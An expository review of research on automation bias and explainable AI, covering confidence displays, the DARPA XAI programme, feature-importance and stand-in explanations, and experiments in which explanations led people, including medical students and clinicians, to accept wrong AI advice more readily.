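An aid can also show how likely it is to be right in each case. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Some pilots saw a graph of the aid's confidence, updated case by case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias. Many said they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, so they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

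In the 2024 experiment, about half of the participants also saw a label on each recommendation stating that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these meant 90 and 60 percent. The results for right and wrong advice were as follows.

| Comparison | Accepting right advice | Rejecting wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuller display, compared with the plain one | More often | No difference |
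| Confidence labels, compared with none | No difference | No difference |
| "Somewhat" confident, compared with "highly" | Less often | More often |

Participants used the labels, taking longer and agreeing with the aid less when it was only somewhat confident. But they became no better at telling right advice from wrong, and the fuller display did not help them more on these missions than on the others.

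Confidence information probably helped the pilots more because the aid's low-confidence advice was usually wrong. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, the aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 percent of the time when it was low. If an operator has two options and sees equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence cases, accepting all the advice gives 57 correct answers in 100, and choosing the other option whenever confidence is low gives 82. If the aid were instead right 90 percent of the time at high confidence and 60 percent at low confidence, accepting all the advice would give 75 correct answers, and rejecting the low-confidence advice would give 65.

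An operator can decide from a low-confidence label alone only when the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. If the advice is more than 50 percent likely to be right, the label only shows where to look harder, and the operator still needs some way of finding the error. This threshold moves if one mistake is worse than the other. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also notes that graded alarms have helped people while they were doing a second task. A person with no time to check anything may gain more from knowing where to look.

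*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) went beyond reporting the aid's confidence. When people on similar missions trusted the aid inappropriately, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. A more transparent display made their use of the advice more accurate, as in the earlier work, but the message did not, and it did not increase the benefit of transparency. The message's lack of effect fits the evidence from fault diagnosis that people can call up every reading they need and still accept a wrong answer.

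### A snow forecast and its raw data

Short's experiments tested whether operators benefit from seeing the data behind a prediction. Students advised a hypothetical school on whether to close, which it should do if at least six inches of snow would fall. They saw a forecast, rated their trust in it, made their decision and then learned how much snow had fallen. Following the forecast gave the right decision 70 percent of the time for some students and 90 percent for others. In half of the trials, the students also saw raw data: icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm towards the school.

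In the first experiment, with 208 students, the forecasts went wrong because weather is hard to predict. The raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when it was wrong, so the data could not help students spot errors. Seeing the data still raised their trust before each decision by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, but they followed the forecast no more often. When they rated each forecaster after ten trials, having seen its results, the data made no difference to their trust.

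Students also made fewer correct decisions with the raw data, but the data may explain this less well than the forecasts, which differed between the trials with and without raw data. Students might well hesitate over a forecast of exactly six inches. Two out of three such forecasts were wrong in the trials without raw data, compared with one out of four in the trials with it. A student who tended to doubt borderline forecasts would therefore have scored better without the raw data, whatever it showed. The difference in forecasts is less likely to explain the rise in trust, because students rated their trust before they knew the outcome.

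In the second experiment, with 163 students, the forecasts went wrong because the algorithm miscalculated, so the raw data could expose an error by disagreeing with the forecast. Across the two experiments, Short found a trend for transparency to help most when the forecasts were less reliable. Students also tended to depend too little on the highly reliable forecasts.

### What an operator can check

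The two kinds of raw data look alike on the screen. Operators can use data that the aid has used correctly to check its arithmetic, but not to detect an error caused by the weather. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar difficulty when they plotted positions from the same faulty receiver that was steering the ship. To catch an error, an operator needs a display that shows a step in the aid's reasoning beside a fact that they can establish independently.

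The fuller display in the 2024 experiment showed operators why the aid erred. Every wrong recommendation came from one of two kinds of mistake. If the aid had overlooked rain in a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph of the aid's calculation. If it had misjudged the effect of the rain, the figure on the graph was wrong, and a separate window listed the right one.

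About a tenth of the right recommendations also contained a mistake too small to change the answer, so a visible mistake was strong evidence that the advice was wrong, but not proof. In 100 missions, a participant who rejected every recommendation with a visible mistake would have rejected all 25 wrong ones and only seven or eight of the 75 right ones. Participants caught no more wrong advice with the fuller display than without it, so they cannot have been consistently comparing the two parts of the screen. They had 25 seconds and an aid that was usually right, and agreeing was easier than checking.

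People may study an aid's display more closely when they expect more errors. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew before each block of missions whether the aid would be 65 or 90 percent reliable. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one, perhaps because they saw too little reason to study the display when errors were rare.

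## Explainable AI and the promise of appropriate trust, 2016 to 2018

The researchers who studied uncrewed vehicles could show people how the aid calculated its advice because they had designed the calculation. Programmers who build a face matcher or a credit scorer with machine learning supply many examples instead of designing the calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, may contain millions of these numbers, and none of them is a rule that an operator could read.

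The expert systems that AI researchers built as decision aids in the 1970s and 1980s consisted of readable rules and could display the chain of rules behind an answer. But they were inflexible, and neural networks came to predict much better. Researchers had to find out how aids based on neural networks worked before anyone could explain them to operators. The field that studies this is called explainable AI, or XAI.

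DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced an explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2016 and had eleven teams building explainable systems by late 2017. The programme's manager, David Gunning, wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) that users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Lee and See had likewise asked designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

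In Gunning's slides, today's model labels a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93. Tomorrow's model would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and its user could say "I know when to trust you". An accompanying diagram shows the transparency assumption as a sequence in which an explanation revises the user's mental model of the system, appropriate trust replaces initial trust or mistrust, and appropriate trust enables appropriate use. DARPA planned to test this assumption by measuring how well users understood the system, how well they did their task and whether they trusted the system appropriately. The plan also covered identifying and correcting errors, but only as "extra credit".

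### Feature importance and stand-in models

A feature-importance explanation estimates how much each input contributed to an output. One method is to change the inputs one at a time and measure how much the output changes. For example, an aid might estimate a loan applicant's risk of default at 70 percent. If substituting an average income lowers the estimate to 45 percent, and substituting a different postcode lowers it only to 68 percent, income contributed more than postcode to this applicant's estimate.

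This method can mislead when either of two inputs would be enough to produce the same result. Suppose an aid refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000 or owes more than $20,000, and an applicant earns $25,000 and owes $25,000. Raising the income alone doesn't change the refusal, and neither does lowering the debt alone. The method therefore gives both an importance of zero, although they are the only reasons for the refusal. More elaborate methods also change inputs in combination. One uses Shapley values, a game-theory method of dividing credit, and would give income and debt half the credit each.

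The other common approach is to build a simple stand-in for the opaque model, such as a short decision tree, and train it to imitate the opaque model's outputs. The two then work in tandem, as Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes: the opaque model makes the predictions and the stand-in explains them. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds a new stand-in for each case. It generates many altered versions of the case, records the opaque model's output for each, and looks for a weighted sum of the inputs, *g*, that makes this total small:

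Σ *w*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

Here *f*(*z*) is the opaque model's output for an altered version *z*, and *w*(*z*) is larger the more closely *z* resembles the original case. The user sees which inputs have the most weight in *g*.

Adadi and Berrada (2018) point out in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a survey of the field, that no theory guarantees that a stand-in represents the original model well. If a stand-in agrees with the model in 95 cases out of 100, then in the other five it gives reasons for an answer that the model did not produce. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that stand-ins tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where an operator is most likely to want an explanation. Explanations can also identify the wrong input. If age and race are correlated, a model that relies on age may appear to rely on race.

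### Four reasons to explain a model

Adadi and Berrada surveyed 381 papers published between 2004 and 2018. They wrote that explainable AI "holds substantial promise for improving trust and transparency" and gave four overlapping reasons to explain a model.

The reason for explanation most closely tied to trust is justification. When an aid produces an unexpected result, people want to know why. An organisation can also use explanations to defend its decisions as fair and ethical, which Adadi and Berrada expect to build trust. Explanations also help people control a system, since those who understand its behaviour can find unknown flaws and correct errors quickly. Developers can improve a model more easily when they know why it produces its outputs. Finally, people may learn something new from a model. Adadi and Berrada's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go much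 better than any human, so people might learn strategies from it.

Trust has a different role in each of these. Control and improvement can make the aid more capable, so that it deserves more trust even if its operators never see an explanation. Justification can change the operator's trust but not the aid. If it only raises trust, it improves calibration for operators who trusted the aid too little and worsens it for those who already trusted it enough. Someone seeking to discover something has to trust that a pattern in the model also exists in the world. Adadi and Berrada conclude that explanations lead to more trustworthy systems, but operators can still trust a more trustworthy system too much.

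Later writers have understood "justify" in two ways. According to Zerilli (2022), most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified, and an honest assessment can find that it is not. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) similarly describes justification as making sure that bias has not produced an unfair decision. But *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) describes the purpose of justification as increasing the credibility of the model's decision and gaining users' trust. An explanation could serve that purpose by making a wrong decision more credible.

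Adadi and Berrada thought the need for explanation grows with a system's opacity and the harm its errors can do. They did not think every system needed explaining, since explanations are expensive to build and use. An aid that chooses advertisements needs little explanation because a bad choice does almost no harm. A wrong diagnosis, however, can injure a patient and discourage hospitals from using diagnostic aids.

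This is a sensible guide to where good explanations would be valuable, but accurate ones may not be available there, because the complexity that makes a model opaque also makes it harder to explain accurately in terms an operator can follow. Afroogh and colleagues call this a paradox because a faithful account of a deep network overwhelms its users, while an account they can follow leaves out or misstates much of what the network does. "Paradox" may be too strong, since a partial explanation can still contain the one fact an operator needs.

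The timing of an explanation raises a similar problem. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) suggests that the drawbacks of explanations may outweigh their benefits once a model has proved its performance. It argues that they may be necessary earlier, while developers still have to work on users' trust and acceptance. Explanations at that stage can expose flaws, which is a good reason to provide them. But if they mainly win acceptance, they raise trust before anyone knows how much trust the system deserves.

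### Norvig's objection

Adadi and Berrada also report a challenge from Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google. In their summary, he argued that people explain their own decisions poorly too, and that watching an AI system's outputs over time is enough to judge how credible they are.

Norvig's own remarks were more moderate. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a talk in Sydney in which he said that people often make a decision first and explain it only when asked, and that the explanation may not be true. He said developers might end up doing the same with machines by training one system to find an answer and another to explain it. In his example, an applicant refused a loan might be told they had too little collateral when the real reason was their skin colour. Nobody could tell this from that one explanation, but a large collection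 of decisions could reveal the bias. He still thought it was "good to have the explanation", alongside other checks.

Suppose an aid approves 60 percent of 200 applicants from one group and 45 percent of 200 equally qualified applicants from another, and gives a plausible reason for every refusal. Each of the 110 refusals in the second group could look reasonable on its own. Yet if the aid treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

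Like any overall accuracy figure, a record of outputs doesn't show which advice is wrong unless someone breaks it down by type of case. Judging accuracy also requires knowing the right answers, and a bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

Adadi and Berrada's survey includes a case where past results would have been a poor guide. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients needed admission to hospital. The networks were much more accurate than older statistical methods, but they had inferred that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die and did not need admission. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. The inference would have looked correct when checked against past deaths, because the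 records contained the same pattern. A doctor who saw the inference stated as a rule could have rejected it immediately.

Simply Statistics' *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) replied to Norvig that if a second, more explainable model can predict the outcome, people should consider using it instead, especially if it is only slightly less accurate. This is a good objection to many stand-in models, but a weaker one to a system that only has to give a reason for an answer another system has already produced, which can be much easier than finding the answer. Such a system might, however, give equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Computerworld also cites researchers who built an explanation system for image recognition and acknowledged that its explanations "do not necessarily have to align with the system's reasoning process".

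### How little the field knew about users

Adadi and Berrada found few attempts to evaluate explanations. They describe three kinds of test, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had set out in 2017: trying an explanation on its intended users in their real task, trying it on lay people in a simpler task, and scoring it by a formal measure without people. Only the first two can show how an explanation affects trust. Adadi and Berrada also mention an early version of a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could better simulate a transparent model with few inputs, but their trust and prediction errors did not change significantly. This single result was not conclusive, but it did not support the hope that explanations would improve trust.

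The survey also included the criticism that ideas from social science were "not sufficiently visible in this field". Miller (2017) similarly wrote that most work on explainable AI relied only on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. By then, psychologists had been studying operators' trust in machines for 30 years. DARPA was something of an exception, since it paid a separate team to review psychological theories of explanation.

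Adadi and Berrada take from Miller's review the finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A sample explanation in Gunning's slides shows why this matters. It identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker because the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. The user can check this against the picture, which is an advantage. But the hairy woodpecker is also black and white, and males of both species have red on the head. If the model had mistaken a hairy woodpecker for a downy one, the user could have confirmed every detail of the explanation and still accepted the wrong answer. A more useful explanation would mention the bill, which is much shorter in the downy woodpecker.

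### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues clarified what the field should aim for in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does. For example, someone might trust an accurate aid because of its pleasant voice. Even if their trust matched the aid's capability, it would be unwarranted, because they would trust the aid just as much if it became less accurate.

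Jacovi and colleagues describe the system's reasoning and its observed behaviour as two possible causes of warranted trust. Norvig's proposal relies on behaviour. An explanation offers access to the reasoning, but it can warrant trust only if it describes that reasoning accurately and the user can judge whether the reasoning is sound.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) concludes that researchers should try to prevent both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, not simply increase trust. Suppose people rate their trust in a good aid at 60 out of 100 and in a bad one at 50. If explanations raise these ratings to 75 and 65, average trust rises by 15 points, but people distinguish between the aids no better than before. If the ratings instead move to 75 and 35, average trust stays at 55, but people distinguish between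 the aids much better. A researcher who looked only at average trust would prefer the first result.

The four reasons in the survey describe what people could gain from good explanations. Adadi and Berrada were summarising motives they found in the literature, so their list is not evidence that explanations produce those gains or calibrate trust.

Ferrario and Loi (2022) tried to specify when explainability fosters trust. On their account, trusting an AI system involves relying on it without monitoring it, and explainability fosters trust only if it gives people a justified belief that the system is trustworthy. An operator can safely spend less time checking when that belief is justified. Otherwise, the explanation has encouraged the same reduction in monitoring that led people in the flight simulations to miss failures.

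Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise the argument from explanation to trust more directly. They reconstruct it from a number of publications, citing Adadi and Berrada as one example. According to the argument, an algorithm supplies an explanation for a model that lacks explainability, the explanation justifies the model's decisions, and people who accept the justification come to trust the model. They object that the justification may not convince anyone, even if the model is explainable, and that trust does not require it, because people can also come to trust a model through its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it.

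They worry that explanations may fail to produce trust, whereas the operator studies suggest that explanations may produce it too easily. Neither argument includes a step that makes trust depend on whether the advice is right. Renftle and colleagues conclude that current algorithms can answer only one kind of question, namely how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes people understand. For a spam filter, the answer might be that it reacts to the sender's domain. The user still has to work out whether a given email is spam.

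Afroogh and colleagues would stop giving ordinary users after-the-fact explanations of opaque models and instead have experts test and certify the models' outputs. They note that doctors used acetaminophen safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. But doctors know the safe dose and which patients should avoid the drug, and operators need similar information about a decision aid. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* proposes that developers specify the uses for which people can and cannot trust an algorithm, and that the same standard apply to algorithms that generate explanations. These specifications would help an operator decide when to use an aid, although even a certified aid will sometimes be wrong within its approved uses.

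### Explanations for debugging, audit and appeal

Explanations have uses other than winning operators' trust, and this is the best reply to these critics. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide the field into research that serves human users and values, and research that examines the models themselves. They argue that researchers have neglected the second kind, which can find and fix bugs in faulty models and extract knowledge from good ones. These uses correspond to control, improvement and discovery, three of Adadi and Berrada's reasons.

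The pneumonia case supports this reply, since removing the false rule about asthma protects patients even if no doctor sees an explanation. A developer or auditor can also treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If it suggests that a model lowers the estimated risk for patients with asthma, they can change only the asthma entry in several hundred patients' records and see whether the predictions change. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and report that developers have benefited more from them than the end users DARPA had in mind.

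Explanations can also help the people a decision affects. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a defendant challenged a court's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its workings were a trade secret, and defendants can't easily contest a score without knowing what went into it, regardless of how much the judge trusts the program.

This use has its own problems when the organisation providing the explanation would prefer the decision to stand. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations produced after the fact are too ambiguous to rely on in such disputes, since there may be several to choose from. For example, the bank could truthfully give either reason for refusing the applicant who earned too little and owed too much. If it mentioned only the debt, the applicant could pay it off, apply again and still be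 refused.

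## Experiments since 2018 on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

A developer or auditor can test an explanation on hundreds of cases, but an operator usually has one case and little time to decide whether the advice is wrong. To find out whether explanations help with that decision, researchers give some people advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then compare how the two groups respond to right and wrong advice.

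### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a pricing model. The final version, published in 2021, covers four experiments with 3,800 participants.

The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying features, such as floor area, by fixed amounts and adding the results. One version used two features and another used eight. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the predicted price. Both groups received the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain a difference in their behaviour.

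In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group estimated the prices without a model.

Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. On these, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so transparency made the model more predictable. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, but they followed its predictions no more closely. People given any of the models would, on average, have done better on these apartments by copying its predictions.

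The other two apartments had odd layouts. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see it. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors in pricing it than people who saw only the prediction, and people without any model made the smallest errors.

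The result held when 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country. It disappeared when 1,000 others estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. The warning led people to correct the model more whether or not they saw the formula, and the difference between those two groups was no longer significant.

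Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested only lay people, one kind of model and a few unusual apartments, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Still, someone with time to study the formula could find the model's weakness, as the researchers did when they used it to choose apartments that the model would overprice.

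### When the aid is not much better than the person

Copying the model helped participants on ordinary apartments because it was more accurate than they were. In many early tests of explanations, the AI was also more accurate than the participants, often by a wider margin. In one study by Lai and Tan, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own, the AI was right 87 percent of the time, and people with the AI's help were right about 75 percent of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy but also made them accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When an aid is this much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results.

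Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared eight results from earlier studies in which people used an aid that explained its advice, on tasks including loan defaults, nutrition and house prices. In every case, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. A test of whether people can catch an aid's errors therefore needs an aid that is about as accurate as they are.

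In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, occupation and marital status. The workers were right 65 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75 percent. After making a prediction, each worker decided whether to keep it or use the AI's.

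Half of the workers also saw a confidence score, which showed how often the AI was right about similar people, for example eight times out of ten. These workers switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high, whereas workers without the scores switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. In Lee and See's terms, the scores gave the workers' trust better resolution, but they did not make the workers' final predictions more accurate.

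The task was part of the reason. Because there were only two possible answers, the AI's confidence in the one it chose could never fall below 50 percent. The workers were also less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, because the people who were hard for the AI to classify were hard for them too. Workers who rightly doubted a prediction therefore had no better answer to replace it with.

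Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using bar charts based on Shapley values to show how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted chance of a high income. The charts affected neither how closely people's trust followed the AI's confidence nor how accurate the final predictions were. But only nine people saw the charts, and each comparison group also had nine, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

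Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 participants. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written reasons for an answer to a logic question.

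People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which had not happened in the earlier studies. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the confidence scores. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people judging beer reviews suggests one way explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. Some reviews began with praise and ended with a complaint. If the aid called such a review favourable and highlighted only the praise, a reader could stop there and miss the complaint. Highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it gave worse results overall than highlighting the evidence for one answer. Bansal and colleagues then tried explaining both answers only when the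 aid was unsure, but this brought no significant improvement.

### Doctors and medical students

Doctors might be more likely to notice a bad explanation than online workers, who have little at stake and no special knowledge of the task. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Afroogh and colleagues report that a systematically biased aid with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

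Wrong predictions can mislead people even without explanations, so the whole loss should not be attributed to the explanations. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) describe the result by saying that the biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate and that standard explanations did not prevent this. The explanations failed as a safeguard, but this is not evidence that they reduced accuracy further.

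Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, isolated the effect of explanations in an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and chose among five drugs for each patient. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that was right in 73.4 percent of cases. The students had scored 61.7 percent on a preliminary test.

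The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, once before the advice and once after it, and a payment rule rewarded honest estimates. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means the probability a student gave to the correct drug. The advice came with a written medical explanation for half of the students.

Explanations raised the students' accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 percent when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 percent when the advice was wrong. Even without explanations, the students followed most of the wrong advice. Explanations reduced their remaining belief in the correct drug by about a third.

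The effect depended on whether a student's first answer had been right:

| Student's first answer | Aid's advice | Accuracy without an explanation | Accuracy with an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When only the student or only the aid was right, explanations moved the student about 14 points towards the aid. This helped students who had started with the wrong drug and harmed those who had started with the correct one.

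Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the aid would have to be to justify how much students changed their estimates. For students who saw explanations, the figure was 88 percent when the advice was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. For students who did not see explanations, the figures were 84 and 76 percent. Students overrated the aid with or without explanations, and the explanations raised the figures by only three or four points.

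Other medical experiments differ on how much correct explanations help. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive different kinds of explanation or none. Correct explanations did not significantly improve the students' accuracy, and misleading ones significantly reduced it.

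Experience may affect whether explanations help. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave lay people and primary care doctors an aid for diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations written by a language model helped lay people when the aid was right and hurt them when it was wrong, but helped experienced doctors in both cases. Both groups did worse on wrong advice when they saw it before forming their own opinion. Similarly, in the apartment study, seeing the formula no longer put people at a disadvantage when they made their own estimates first.

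The explanation can also be wrong independently of the advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an imperfect aid. Depending on the set-up, they saw a written explanation, a visual one, both or neither. The written explanations led to overreliance. Explanations improved performance when right advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with a faulty one. A faulty explanation of right advice made performance worse, and a correct explanation of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with the advice.

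Every detail of an explanation can be correct even when the answer is wrong. For example, an aid could accurately describe a shadow on an X-ray and still name the wrong disease. Bad explanations help an operator recognise bad advice if they mostly accompany it.

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) report a more favourable result. Their aid checked X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained its diagnoses with examples chosen according to a theory of how people learn from teachers. Medical experts who saw the examples could predict the aid's diagnoses, and they were more likely to approve a diagnosis when it was right than when it was wrong. But experts can read X-rays themselves, so this difference alone does not show how much the examples helped.

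### How accurate an aid has to be before explanations pay

Because explanations can help with right advice and harm with wrong advice, their average effect depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose they add *g* points of accuracy when the advice is right and cost *h* points when it is wrong. If the aid is right with probability *p*, the average change is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

This is positive when

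*p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

In the experiment with Chinese medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the aid was right (*g*) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the aid was wrong (*h*). With effects of this size, explanations improve average accuracy if the aid is right more than 4.9/11.2, or about 44 percent, of the time. The aid was right 73.4 percent of the time, and explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points.

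The estimates of *g* and *h* are uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 4.9 to 7.7 for the gain and 1.8 to 8.0 for the loss. Combining the most favourable ends gives a break-even point of 19 percent, and the least favourable ends give 62 percent. An earlier draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reported a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would give 52 percent. The aid is above all of these break-even points, so the conclusion that explanations helped on average is fairly secure.

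In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the break-even point is close to the aid's accuracy. Correct explanations may not have helped the novices tested by Teng and colleagues. If *g* is zero and *h* is not, the break-even point is 100 percent, and explanations would do harm unless the aid were always right.

Some students in the Chinese experiment saw a single recommendation, and others saw the aid's two leading options with a probability for each. With a single recommendation, the gain was 6.6 points and the loss 3.1, for a break-even point of 32 percent. With probabilities, the gain was 6.0 and the loss 6.6, for a break-even point of 52 percent. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating the aid's uncertainty makes explanations more harmful.

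That conclusion goes further than the figures allow. The two losses differ by 3.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. Students who saw probabilities also started from a higher rate. When the advice was wrong, they gave the correct drug 18.2 percent of the time without an explanation and 11.6 percent with one, compared with 10.4 and 7.3 percent for students who saw a single recommendation. So even with explanations, students who saw probabilities resisted wrong advice more often than those who saw only a recommendation.

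Across all cases, students averaged about 68 percent accuracy without explanations and 71 percent with them, but this gain does not mean that explanations improved anyone's judgement of the advice. A student who put all 100 points on the aid's recommendation every time would have averaged 73.4 percent. The explanations improved results by bringing students closer to copying the aid, much as they had in the earlier studies where the aid was far better than its users.

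The break-even formula also treats a point lost as no worse than a point gained. If a lost point costs *k* times as much as a gained one, the condition becomes

*p* > *kh*/(*g* + *kh*).

With the figures from the Chinese experiment, explanations stop being worthwhile on average once *k* exceeds about 3.5. If they mostly help students choose the better of two harmless drugs, but sometimes lead them to choose a drug that could kill the patient, the true value of *k* could be far higher. Khanna and colleagues value explanations by assuming that every diagnostic error costs $11,000, so their calculation ignores differences in how harmful the errors are.

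The values of *g* and *h* may also differ for another aid. If they stayed the same, the formula would imply that explanations become more worthwhile as aids improve. But people may study an explanation less carefully when they expect few errors, as the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues with uncrewed vehicles suggested. An aid's designers would need to measure both effects again at the accuracy they expect in use.

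The effect of explanations also depended on students' first answers, as the table shows. Among students who had started with the correct drug, explanations raised accuracy by 0.6 points when the aid was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when the aid was wrong. Explanations would therefore help this group only if the aid were right in more than 96 percent of these cases. For students who had started with a wrong drug, the threshold was about 9 percent. Explanations could be shown only to the second group, but identifying those students would require already having the correct answer.

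### Opposing effects of feature explanations

Most of the medical explanations were written in prose, but experiments published in 2026 have also re-examined feature-importance explanations. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people an AI's help with a price-classification task and showed some of them these explanations. They counted how often people gave up a wrong first judgement for right advice (a "positive consultation") and how often they gave up a right judgement for wrong advice (a "negative consultation").

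The explanations had opposing effects on negative consultations. Greater transparency was directly linked to fewer of them. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

An explanation could therefore help some people notice an error and reassure others, and an experimenter who sees only an average effect close to zero may conclude that it did nothing. However, the evidence for these separate pathways is weaker than the evidence from directly comparing groups, because Matschak and colleagues controlled who received explanations but not how much each person trusted the AI or held it responsible. People who already felt inclined to follow the AI might also have rated it as more competent.

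In Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues' *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), 218 people judged how suitable six applicants were for a job. They read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 percent too low. Half the participants also received explanations of the scores. Participants could settle on any rating, as people often do with advice in real decisions, rather than having to accept or reject a score outright.

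Participants moved further away from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, partly because the inaccurate scores violated their expectations. But those who saw explanations moved away from the inaccurate scores less than those who did not. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. The researchers had expected explanations to make inaccurate scores easier to detect, for instance by showing that the algorithm had given little credit for experience that the CV described at length.

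This is a worse result than the one among the Chinese medical students, who at least gained when the advice was right. But the wrong scores in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment were all too low, so it does not show whether explanations would also make people accept scores that were too high.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, had a milder result. People received advice about cars from an aid that combined several kinds of input. Explanations made them follow right advice more often but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice. Separately, showing them what the aid had concluded from each kind of input made them follow its advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Neither kind of information improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

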